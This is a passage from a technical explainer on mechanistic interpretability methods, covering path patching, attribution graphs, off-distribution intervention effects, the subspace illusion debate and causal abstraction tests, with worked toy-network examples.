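When every copy equals x, this is the original network. Setting one copy to 0 and leaving the others at 1 gives the effect of one path.

| Path | Copy set to 0 | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → Y | x₁ | 4 | −1 |
| x → A → Y | x₂ | 3 | −2 |
| x → B → Y | x₃ | 4 | −1 |
| x → A → B → Y | x₄ | 3 | −2 |
| All four | all | 0 | −5 |

The separate effects add up to −6 instead of −5 because B can't fall below zero. Paths interact just as components do. Restoring only x₄ in the alternative prompt raises Y by 1, half the size of the effect of replacing only x₄ in the original prompt.

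The number of paths grows quickly with the number of layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, and a path can go through or around each one, so there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) paths at a single position, even without separating the heads. Researchers therefore usually patch connections between particular heads and work backwards from the output. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, describes this as the most widely accepted technique in mechanistic interpretability at the time, but notes that by itself it only identifies which heads matter.

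Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching mainly to test a proposed explanation. A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and gives all the others the alternative input. If the list is complete, the output should hardly change. The score is

1 − (average change with only the unlisted paths altered) / (average change with all paths altered).

Suppose someone claims that only the two paths that avoid B matter in the four-node network. Altering the other two paths lowers Y from 5 to 3, so the claim explains 1 − 2/5, or 60 per cent.

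They applied the test to the two-head mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, in which one head records the previous token and an induction head uses that record to continue a repeated sequence. They used a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and 100,000 pieces of web text. The paths in the simplest version of the account explained only 28.2 per cent of what two induction heads contributed to the model's predictions. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6 per cent, and letting the mechanism match up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent. One of the two heads also seemed to copy tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them, and adding the paths for this copying raised the figure to 73.5 per cent. The mechanism is real, but it explains much less of what these heads do than the usual description suggests.

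A list of paths can score highly and still omit part of a mechanism. In the network where Y = 1 − A + B, the list could omit both paths from A without lowering the score, because altering them together does not change Y. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that such cancellation may occur on the chosen data but not on other inputs.

### The recanting witness

In the four-node network, A lies on the path under study, x → A → B → Y, and also on x → A → Y, which bypasses B. In 2005, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called a variable in this position a recanting witness, a name that suggests someone who changes their story. Measuring the effect along the path under study requires A to have its alternative value as an input to B and its original value as an input to Y.

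In a study of people this is a serious obstacle. Take an invented version of Pearl's drug example. Patients take aspirin whenever they have a headache, and aspirin cures the disease only in patients without one. A trial finds that half the patients have headaches whether or not they get the drug. The question is how many untreated patients would be cured if the drug affected their headaches only for the purpose of deciding whether to take aspirin. Two populations fit the trial equally well:

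| Population | Who has headaches | Cured through this path |
|---|---|---|
| First | The same half with and without the drug | None |
| Second | One half without the drug, the other half with it | Half |

In the second population, the cured patients have no headache without the drug but would have had one with it, so they take aspirin while free of headaches. No trial that gives each patient a single treatment can distinguish the two populations, even if it also assigns aspirin at random. Doing so would require observing whether the same patient has a headache both with and without the drug, which the fundamental problem of causal inference rules out.

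Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component a researcher might patch, since earlier components always have a route around that component. We can still calculate the effect in a network because we control the program. We can compute A on both prompts, then send one value to B and the other to Y.

Path patching makes the run less realistic because it gives different values of A to different components. In an ordinary run, every component that reads A receives the same value. Ordinary patching preserves this, although it may combine A with activity from another prompt. With path patching, neither a prompt nor a single setting of A could produce the patched run. The calculated effect follows exactly from the network's equations, but it may be a poor guide to how the network behaves when every component that reads A receives the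 same value. Closely matched prompts reduce the problem because they make the two values of A more alike.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Anthropic that maps many such connections at once for a single prompt. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates a model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts.

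That is too inaccurate for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues make a separate version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. This makes the outputs match exactly on that prompt, but the two models may still use different mechanisms and can respond differently once anything changes.

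The nodes of the attribution graph are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t.

The connection strength from s to t sums all the routes that run through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. An edge is therefore a direct effect that can combine many paths through the original network. The edges leading into a feature add up to its input, but the feature activates only if this input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 1.2, 0.6 and −0.5, for a total of 1.3. Removing the source of the 0.6 lowers the input to 0.7 and switches the feature off.

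In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs from the word, through features that promote its first letter, to features that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends. The graph can't show this because it holds attention patterns fixed, so it traces the information that moves between words without explaining why attention moved it.

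Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing only 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. It keeps nodes that influence the output indirectly, so it can retain the kind of intermediate feature that was missing from the list circuit in Pythia. But a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so there is still a trade-off between making the graph small and making it complete.

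A chain of strong edges doesn't show that the output depends on the first node. If B = A and Y = 1 − A + B, an attribution graph would have strong edges from A to B, from B to Y and from A to Y, although changing A has no effect on Y. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* discusses Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation, production and dependence. In Hall's view, only production is transitive. An edge resembles production because it measures how much one feature adds to another, but testing for dependence requires changing the feature.

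Ameisen and colleagues run such tests in the original model by pushing its activity along a feature's direction and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results generally agreed with the graphs in direction and rough pattern, with some deviations. In May 2025, Anthropic made the method available for models with public weights. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. The software, *circuit-tracer*, lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes, so outside researchers can check a graph in the same way.

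Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, though they said the share was hard to measure precisely. Their published examples came from these successes, and even there a graph showed only part of the mechanism.

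## Internal states the network does not reach by itself

When researchers check an attribution graph by pushing a model's activity along a feature's direction, they may put the model into a state that no text would produce. The same can happen whenever an intervention changes one part of a network and leaves the rest alone. The intervention still shows exactly what the network would do in that state. But researchers usually want to know how the network works on ordinary inputs, so they must also assume, though they seldom say so, that its behavior in the altered state is evidence of how it ordinarily works.

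The argument against relying on this premise goes as follows:

1. An explanation of a behaviour describes how the network produces it on ordinary inputs.
2. An intervention shows how later layers respond to an altered state.
3. Often, no ordinary input produces that state.
4. Later layers may respond to it through a computation that no ordinary input sets off.
5. A measured effect may therefore come from a computation that plays no part in the behaviour.

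The first premise doesn't apply to someone who only wants to control a model. The second is true by construction. The third needs evidence. The fourth is plausible because training adjusts a network only for the states that its training inputs produce, so its responses to other states are side effects. Even if all four hold, it follows only that an effect *can* mislead, not that any given effect does.

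### How patched states leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove the third premise for a simple case. Call a state natural if some ordinary input produces it, and suppose a component's activation has two coordinates whose natural values fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

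√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

The patched state is therefore outside the disc, but this pair is the extreme case. If the natural states are spread evenly over the disc and we pick pairs at random, only about 9.5 per cent of patched states are outside it.

The proof extends to any number of coordinates. If patching never leaves the set of natural states, the set must contain every combination of values that the coordinates take separately. Each value in such a combination occurs in some natural state, so we can build the combination by copying the values into a natural state one at a time, and every step stays inside the set. The only convex shape that contains all such combinations is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

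When activations are correlated, many combinations of their individual values never occur. In the first toy network, A and B are both +1 after a singular noun and both −1 after a plural one. Patching A alone from one kind of sentence into the other always gives A and B opposite signs, which no sentence produces.

Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence that three common methods cause in language models:

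- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between a component's average activations under two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its own reconstruction of it.
- Learned-subspace patching swaps the part of an activation that lies in a subspace found by training.

They used the earth mover's distance to compare the altered activations with the natural ones they were meant to match. This is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, it was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

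Reconstructing the activations with the autoencoder moved them even though nobody had edited a feature. An experiment that edits a feature in the reconstruction therefore starts from an unnatural state unless it adds the reconstruction error back. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the three methods are invalid, since how far the activations move doesn't show whether later layers respond differently.

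### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some differences have no effect on later computation. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v to h does not change the result when Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh. Such vectors make up the null space of W. The unnatural pair of A and B in the toy network is similarly harmless, because no later equation contains B.

Divergence can also be harmless when later layers ignore some of the detail in a value. Suppose they use only its sign, and the value is usually +1 in short texts and +3 in long ones. Patching +1 into a long text may create a combination that never occurs on its own, but the output doesn't change because the sign is the same.

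Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it opens a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the intervention. A small network shows how badly this can mislead. Let P be 1 after a singular noun and Q be 1 after a plural noun, with both 0 otherwise. H is a ReLU unit, a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs, and Y is again the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are":

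H = max(0, P + Q − 1)

Y = 2P − 2Q + 5H

| Run | P | Q | H | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager" | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| "The managers" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| "Yesterday" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yesterday", Q set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| "The manager", Q set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +5 |

The plural feature favours "are" on every natural input, but setting Q to 1 on "The manager" raises Y by 3, which suggests that the feature favours "is". This misleading result comes entirely from H, which fires only when someone intervenes. The same intervention on "Yesterday" correctly shows that the feature favours "are", because P = 0 and Q = 1 is a natural combination.

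Using the state with P = Q = 1 is a problem for some claims but not others. We can correctly conclude from the run that setting Q to 1 after a singular noun makes "is" more likely, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network ordinarily uses Q to favour "is". Even a change in the null space can undermine a claim about individual neurons, because it can change what each neuron contributes while leaving the sum the same. But researchers have to move the activation along a direction to confirm that it has no effect.

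Grant and colleagues give an example in which mean-difference patching opens a hidden pathway. A network assigns an activation (a, b, c, d) to class A if the outputs of three ReLU units add up to more than zero:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

Each class has two natural states. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this vector to the class B states.

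| State | Activation | Units 1, 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Judged by the output, the patch succeeds on both class B states, turning them into class A. But the first success comes from unit 3, which is zero for all four natural states.

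A hidden pathway can also have an effect that a researcher can miss. In an extended version of the example, unit 3 and a signal from the context both raise the score of a third class, C. After the patch on the first B state, C wins once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas on natural states the signal would have to exceed at least 1.25. A researcher who tests only contexts with signals below 0.75 sees the expected class A every time. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, although it is impossible to test every context.

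### The subspace illusion

Researchers also patch single directions within a component. If h(x) is the component's activation on the original prompt and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h(x) + [v·h(x') − v·h(x)] v.

Patching a direction v in an activation gives the activation its alternative value along v and leaves its components at right angles to v unchanged. To find this direction, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which trains v until patching it changes the output as intended.

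*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching activations along a direction from one prompt to another can change the output by combining two parts that would each have no effect if patched alone. The disconnected part differs between the prompts but does not affect the output. The dormant part could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

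Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output, using three hidden values:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

Y = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when the original input is 1 and the patched value comes from a run with input 5.

| Patched part | Hidden values | Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
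| h₁ and h₂, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4/√2 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The whole difference comes from h₁, but moving the activation by that amount along the direction adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. This gives h₂ a value that it never has on an ordinary input, and the output becomes 5, as it would if the researcher had patched h₃.

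In GPT-2 Small, each MLP turns the activations of 3,072 neurons into a vector with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect-object task. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP, at the end of the sentence, to represent which of the two names comes first. This MLP comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained another direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference on names and sentence templates not used in training. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the patch reverses the model's preference on average.

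| Patched part | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Its connected part only | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Its disconnected part only | 0 | 13.9 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the residual stream, the connected part of a direction is the part that the name movers can read. Patching the direction there works almost as well without its disconnected part, and patching the whole activation has a similar effect. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the original answer.

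Makelov and colleagues can't rule out that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and that patching a direction separates them, but they consider it unlikely. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. The researchers' construction also predicts a misleading direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, whereas known circuits usually rely on few MLPs. The best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't contain a signal learned in training.

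The illusion also helps explain why successfully editing a fact is weak evidence for where a model recalls it. Meng and colleagues edited facts by adding the product of two vectors to one MLP layer's weights. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate these edits with interventions on a single direction. Without the disconnected part, the interventions had almost no effect. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

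### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally cause variation along directions that the next layer doesn't use, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

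To show this, they apply the test to h₃, which everyone agrees does carry the input in the copying network. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves the connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 per cent of the full effect, so h₃ would count as an illusion under this test.

This result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a length of 1, but this vector has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect. But rescaling the connected part of the misleading direction also gives 5, so the rescaled test accepts both directions. A network with a single output has only one connected direction, and the test always patches that one. GPT-2 Small's MLPs have 768 connected dimensions, so the toy network is a poor guide to the test's reliability there.

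Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They got about the same figure when they repeated the experiment, compared with about 70 per cent for the residual stream. They interpret 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. They warn that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. In that example, however, the two answers are almost equally likely from the start. In the indirect-object task, the odds in favour of the correct name are typically about 33 to 1, and reducing the logit difference by 46.7 per cent would lower them to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with such an effect would together reverse the answer.

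The reply is strongest on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer, so it is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts. In a shorter version of their paper, published under the same title, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) wrote that the effect seemed strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

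Both sides accept that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to the task, but they disagree about whether the method gave a false result. A researcher who counts changed answers would leave the MLP out of the circuit, while one who relies on the logit difference might include it. Grant and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the reply, define movement along a dormant direction as divergence, because ordinary inputs don't produce variation along it. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about what to call the effect and which measure to trust.

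### Keeping interventions close to natural states

One remedy is to penalise divergence while training the direction. Grant and colleagues use the counterfactual latent loss, which compares the patched activation ĥ with a target h*. The target is the average of natural activations that have the properties the patch is meant to produce. The penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*),

where the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of this penalty to the usual objective reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate.

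They also tested a version that covers only the dimensions thought to matter and omits the usual objective, using simulated activations from ten classes. The earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for ordinary training. The penalised version also did better when they trained it on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar classes.

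The penalty requires researchers to say in advance which natural activations have the right properties, so it partly assumes the account they want to test. Suitable examples can also be scarce, and Grant and colleagues had to generate them for the language model. They also acknowledge that a small distance doesn't guarantee safety. In the network with P and Q, setting Q to just 0.1 on "The manager" makes H equal 0.1 and raises Y from 2 to 2.3, so the plural feature still appears to favour "is".

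Another option is to move the patched state back among the natural ones. In the mean-difference example, the state that activated unit 3 was (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The closest point on the line between the two natural class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero there, and the patch no longer works. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect came from divergence. But no input produces the new state either, and the network doesn't assign it to class A even though it lies halfway between two class A states. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how the network recognises class A.

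Researchers can also leave the intervention as it is and flag suspicious results. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during chatbot training, uses the Mahalanobis distance for this. It measures how far a point is from the average, taking into account how natural activations vary and correlate. If the three natural combinations of P and Q are equally common, each has a distance of 1.41, while the combination P = Q = 1 has a distance of 2.83 and stands out. But the average, with P and Q both at one third, has a distance of 0 even though no input produces it. Flagging by distance can therefore miss states that lie between natural ones but never occur naturally.

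Nadaf's library labels an outlying patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. Either label can be wrong, because a genuine cause may also have a large effect, and a dormant change has little effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues suggest isolating the unnatural part of the patched activation and adding it to many natural activations to see whether the output changes. This test is more direct, but it can still miss contexts outside the sample.

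Using values from real prompts avoids the extreme values that zero ablation can produce, but combining them with the rest of the network's activations may still create a state the network does not reach by itself. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at the patched position. Replacing the entire stream at one position also gives that position a natural state, but it changes everything the stream carries there, not just the feature of interest.

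The network with P and Q has the same trade-off. Giving "The manager" both values from "The managers" produces a natural state and the correct output of −2, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to each feature. No natural state has P and Q both at 1, so a researcher who accepts only natural states cannot ask what the plural feature would do after a singular noun. The answer isn't needed to explain ordinary behaviour, where that combination never occurs, but it matters a great deal to someone who plans to steer the model by setting Q, because steering will produce the combination.

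## Matching components to concepts by causal abstraction

A patching experiment can show that a component affects the output without showing what information it holds. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and changing one of its neurons changes the total. The neuron might hold the first number, the sum of the first two, or something else. To find out, a researcher can write down an algorithm the network might follow, use it to predict the exact output after a change to the neuron, and compare the prediction with the actual output.

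An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond to interventions in the same way. The algorithm leaves out most of the network's detail, but each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same result as changing that part.

### Testing for a partial sum

The adding network comes from a tutorial by Stanford AI Lab. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum S, keeps the third number separately, and then adds the two together. A researcher who suspects that a location L in the hidden layer holds S can test this as follows:

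1. Run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. S is 4 and the total is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. S is 9 and the total is 15.
3. Return to [1, 3, 5], but set S to 9. The algorithm now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on [1, 3, 5], but give L the activation it has on [4, 5, 6]. If the output is 14, this supports the hypothesis.

Other hypotheses about L predict other totals:

| What L holds | Predicted total |
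|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |
| First number | 12 |
| Second number | 11 |
| Third number | 10 |
| First + second | 14 |
| First + third | 13 |
| Second + third | 12 |
| All three | 15 |

A total of 12 would leave two possibilities, so the researcher would need another pair of inputs. If the second input were [7, 5, 6], for example, the two hypotheses would predict 15 and 12.

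This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. It is done the same way as activation patching, but the algorithm predicts a specific output for each swap, so the two inputs don't have to be closely matched. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

A network can do its task perfectly and still score badly on this measure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, which sets out the mathematical theory, give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

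P = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Q = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

R = x₁ + x₂

Z = (P + Q + R) / 2

For the inputs 7 and 3, P is 4, Q is 0, R is 10 and Z is 7. They simplify the network to an algorithm with one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The algorithm outputs the number this variable marks as larger. They present it as an exact abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. Suppose we keep the inputs 7 and 3 but take P and Q from a run on 2 and 5, where they are 0 and 3. The variable now marks the second number as larger, so the algorithm outputs 3, while the network outputs (0 + 3 + 10)/2 = 6.5. The algorithm gives the right answer on every ordinary input, but its variable doesn't match what the network uses. P and Q together hold the size of the gap between the two numbers, and the network never uses the information about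 which number is larger.

### The formal definition

The general definition uses two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i under consideration,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

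If the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups. Geiger and colleagues show that we can always break this kind of simplification into three steps: ignoring some neurons, treating each remaining group as one variable, and treating different activations of a group as the same value, so that thousands of different activations might all count as "true".

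Researchers usually check much less than the definition requires. They compare only the final outputs, not the whole state, and test only a sample of interchange interventions.

### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. In the next example, the partial sum S and the third number w are mixed across two neurons:

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8w

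h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6w

Y = −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂

Y equals S + w, so the network adds correctly. The table shows what happens when we swap different parts of the hidden layer from a run on [4, 5, 6] into a run on [1, 3, 5].

| Swapped part | h₁ | h₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.6 | 6.2 | 9 |
| First neuron | 0.6 | 6.2 | 8.56 |
| Second neuron | −1.6 | 10.8 | 15.44 |
| The combination 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ | 1.4 | 10.2 | 14 |

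A weighted combination of the two neurons encodes S, though neither neuron does alone. If we rotate the axes so that one points along this combination, S has its own coordinate and we can swap it without affecting w.

Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger, Wu and co-workers, finds such a rotation by training. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that the variable may occupy. Each training step then works like this:

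1. Take two inputs, x and x'. Run the algorithm on x with the chosen variable set to its value on x', and record the output y*.
2. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the layer's activations by a matrix R, which rotates them.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates for x with those for x', and leave the rest alone.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
5. Adjust R so that the network gives y* a higher probability next time. The network's own weights never change.

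If D is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets all others to zero, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, the patched activation is

ĥ = R⁻¹[D R h(x') + (I − D) R h(x)].

The training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(y* | x, ĥ),

where the sum runs over all the training pairs and p is the probability that the network gives to y* when it runs on x with the patched activation. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training. With a single coordinate, this is the same as patching one direction, as in the indirect-object experiments in the previous section.

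### Why unrestricted maps prove too much

A rotation is one way of assigning new coordinates to activations, and the definition of causal abstraction permits many others. Any map will do if it is reversible, so that the researcher can turn the swapped coordinates back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test meaningless. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

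- **Countable inputs.** It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text, because every text is a finite string of tokens.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- **Reachable answers.** In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give that answer, with no ties.
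- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a coordinate of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network performs the task correctly on every input.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time, and the adding network illustrates the main idea. Every input produces a different activation, so the map can assign each activation a code number and write it in every coordinate. Suppose [1, 3, 5] gets the code 17 and [4, 5, 6] gets 42. Any single coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up the value of any variable from it. If we replace the first coordinate for [1, 3, 5] with the one for [4, 5, 6], we get the pair (42, 17), which no ordinary input produces. The map still has to turn this pair back into an activation, and we can choose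 an unused one that makes the network output whatever the algorithm predicts.

| Coordinates | Where they come from | Output if the first coordinate is "first + second" | Output if it is "second + third" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (17, 17) | Ordinary run on [1, 3, 5] | 9 | 9 |
| (42, 42) | Ordinary run on [4, 5, 6] | 15 | 15 |
| (42, 17) | First coordinate swapped | 14 | 12 |

We never run out of unused activations because the network's activations are continuous. Uncountably many of them produce each answer, whereas ordinary runs and swaps together use only countably many. Both algorithms in the table therefore score 100 per cent on the same network. The predicted answers come from the map, which has the algorithm built into it, and the network only has to be able to produce them.

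### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this using reversible neural networks as maps. In the first task, a network received two pairs of objects, each object a list of four random numbers, and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no otherwise. A small network with three hidden layers learned the task almost perfectly, and the researchers compared it with three algorithms.

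The first algorithm computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second has a separate step only for whether the left pair matches. With rotations as maps, both algorithms scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the variables are easiest to find early in the network. With reversible networks as maps, both scored close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The third algorithm stores the first object and does everything else in one step. It scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the layers contain the first object and suspect that their maps were too small to use it.

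When they replaced the trained network with one that had random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent. A random network doesn't perform the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the problem evidently occurs there too.

They found the same with language models on the indirect-object task. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the giver's name came first or second in the sentence. They tested it on the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, training each map on a million interventions. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the algorithm matched models of every size when the maps were complex, and it scored 100 per cent on models with random weights. The scores were lower for the two smaller models after training, perhaps because their activations had become too similar for the map to separate.

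The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map matched the algorithm almost perfectly before and throughout training. Simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close only at the end, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested networks that they had trained to use known algorithms. The task combined three comparisons, p, q and r, each of which is true if two objects match. The answer is "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is logically the same as "q and (p or r)". The first formula suggests an algorithm with the variables "p and q" and "q and r", and the second suggests one with "q" and "p or r". The researchers trained two networks, one to use each algorithm, with interchange intervention training, which changes a network's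 weights so that the network gives the algorithm's answers after swaps as well as on ordinary inputs. They then tested each network for both algorithms. The table shows the approximate scores in the second layer, where they had placed the variables.

| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Complex map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Same | 100% | 100% |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Other | 75% | Almost 100% |
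| q and (p or r) | Same | 100% | 100% |
| q and (p or r) | Other | 65% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks, but complex maps didn't identify it in either. This is stronger evidence against complex maps than the results from random networks, because these networks perform the task and a researcher would have been choosing between two sensible algorithms.

### Restricting the map

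Allowing only rotations or other linear maps is a partial safeguard, because a linear map has much less capacity to perform the task itself. Another argument for this restriction is that each layer of a network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so later layers can easily read information stored along a direction. However, Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of it. A linear map can also find a direction that works only because it activates a dormant pathway.

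The restriction also assumes that networks store variables linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Csordás and co-workers found that some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences don't. In these networks, a vector's direction encoded which symbol was stored, and its size encoded the symbol's position. If a symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can give them separate coordinates.

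For large language models, the answer depends partly on what counts as non-linear. Engels and co-workers found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as an example of non-linear representation, while Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite it as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension. They add that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Both descriptions of the circle are defensible. The day corresponds to an angle, which is not a linear function of the activations, but the circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can give that plane two coordinates of its own. A researcher can therefore swap one day for another with distributed alignment search, without needing the kind of map that makes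 the test trivial. The same is true of numbers, which Kantamneni and Tegmark found along a helix, as long as the space containing the helix holds nothing else that affects the output.

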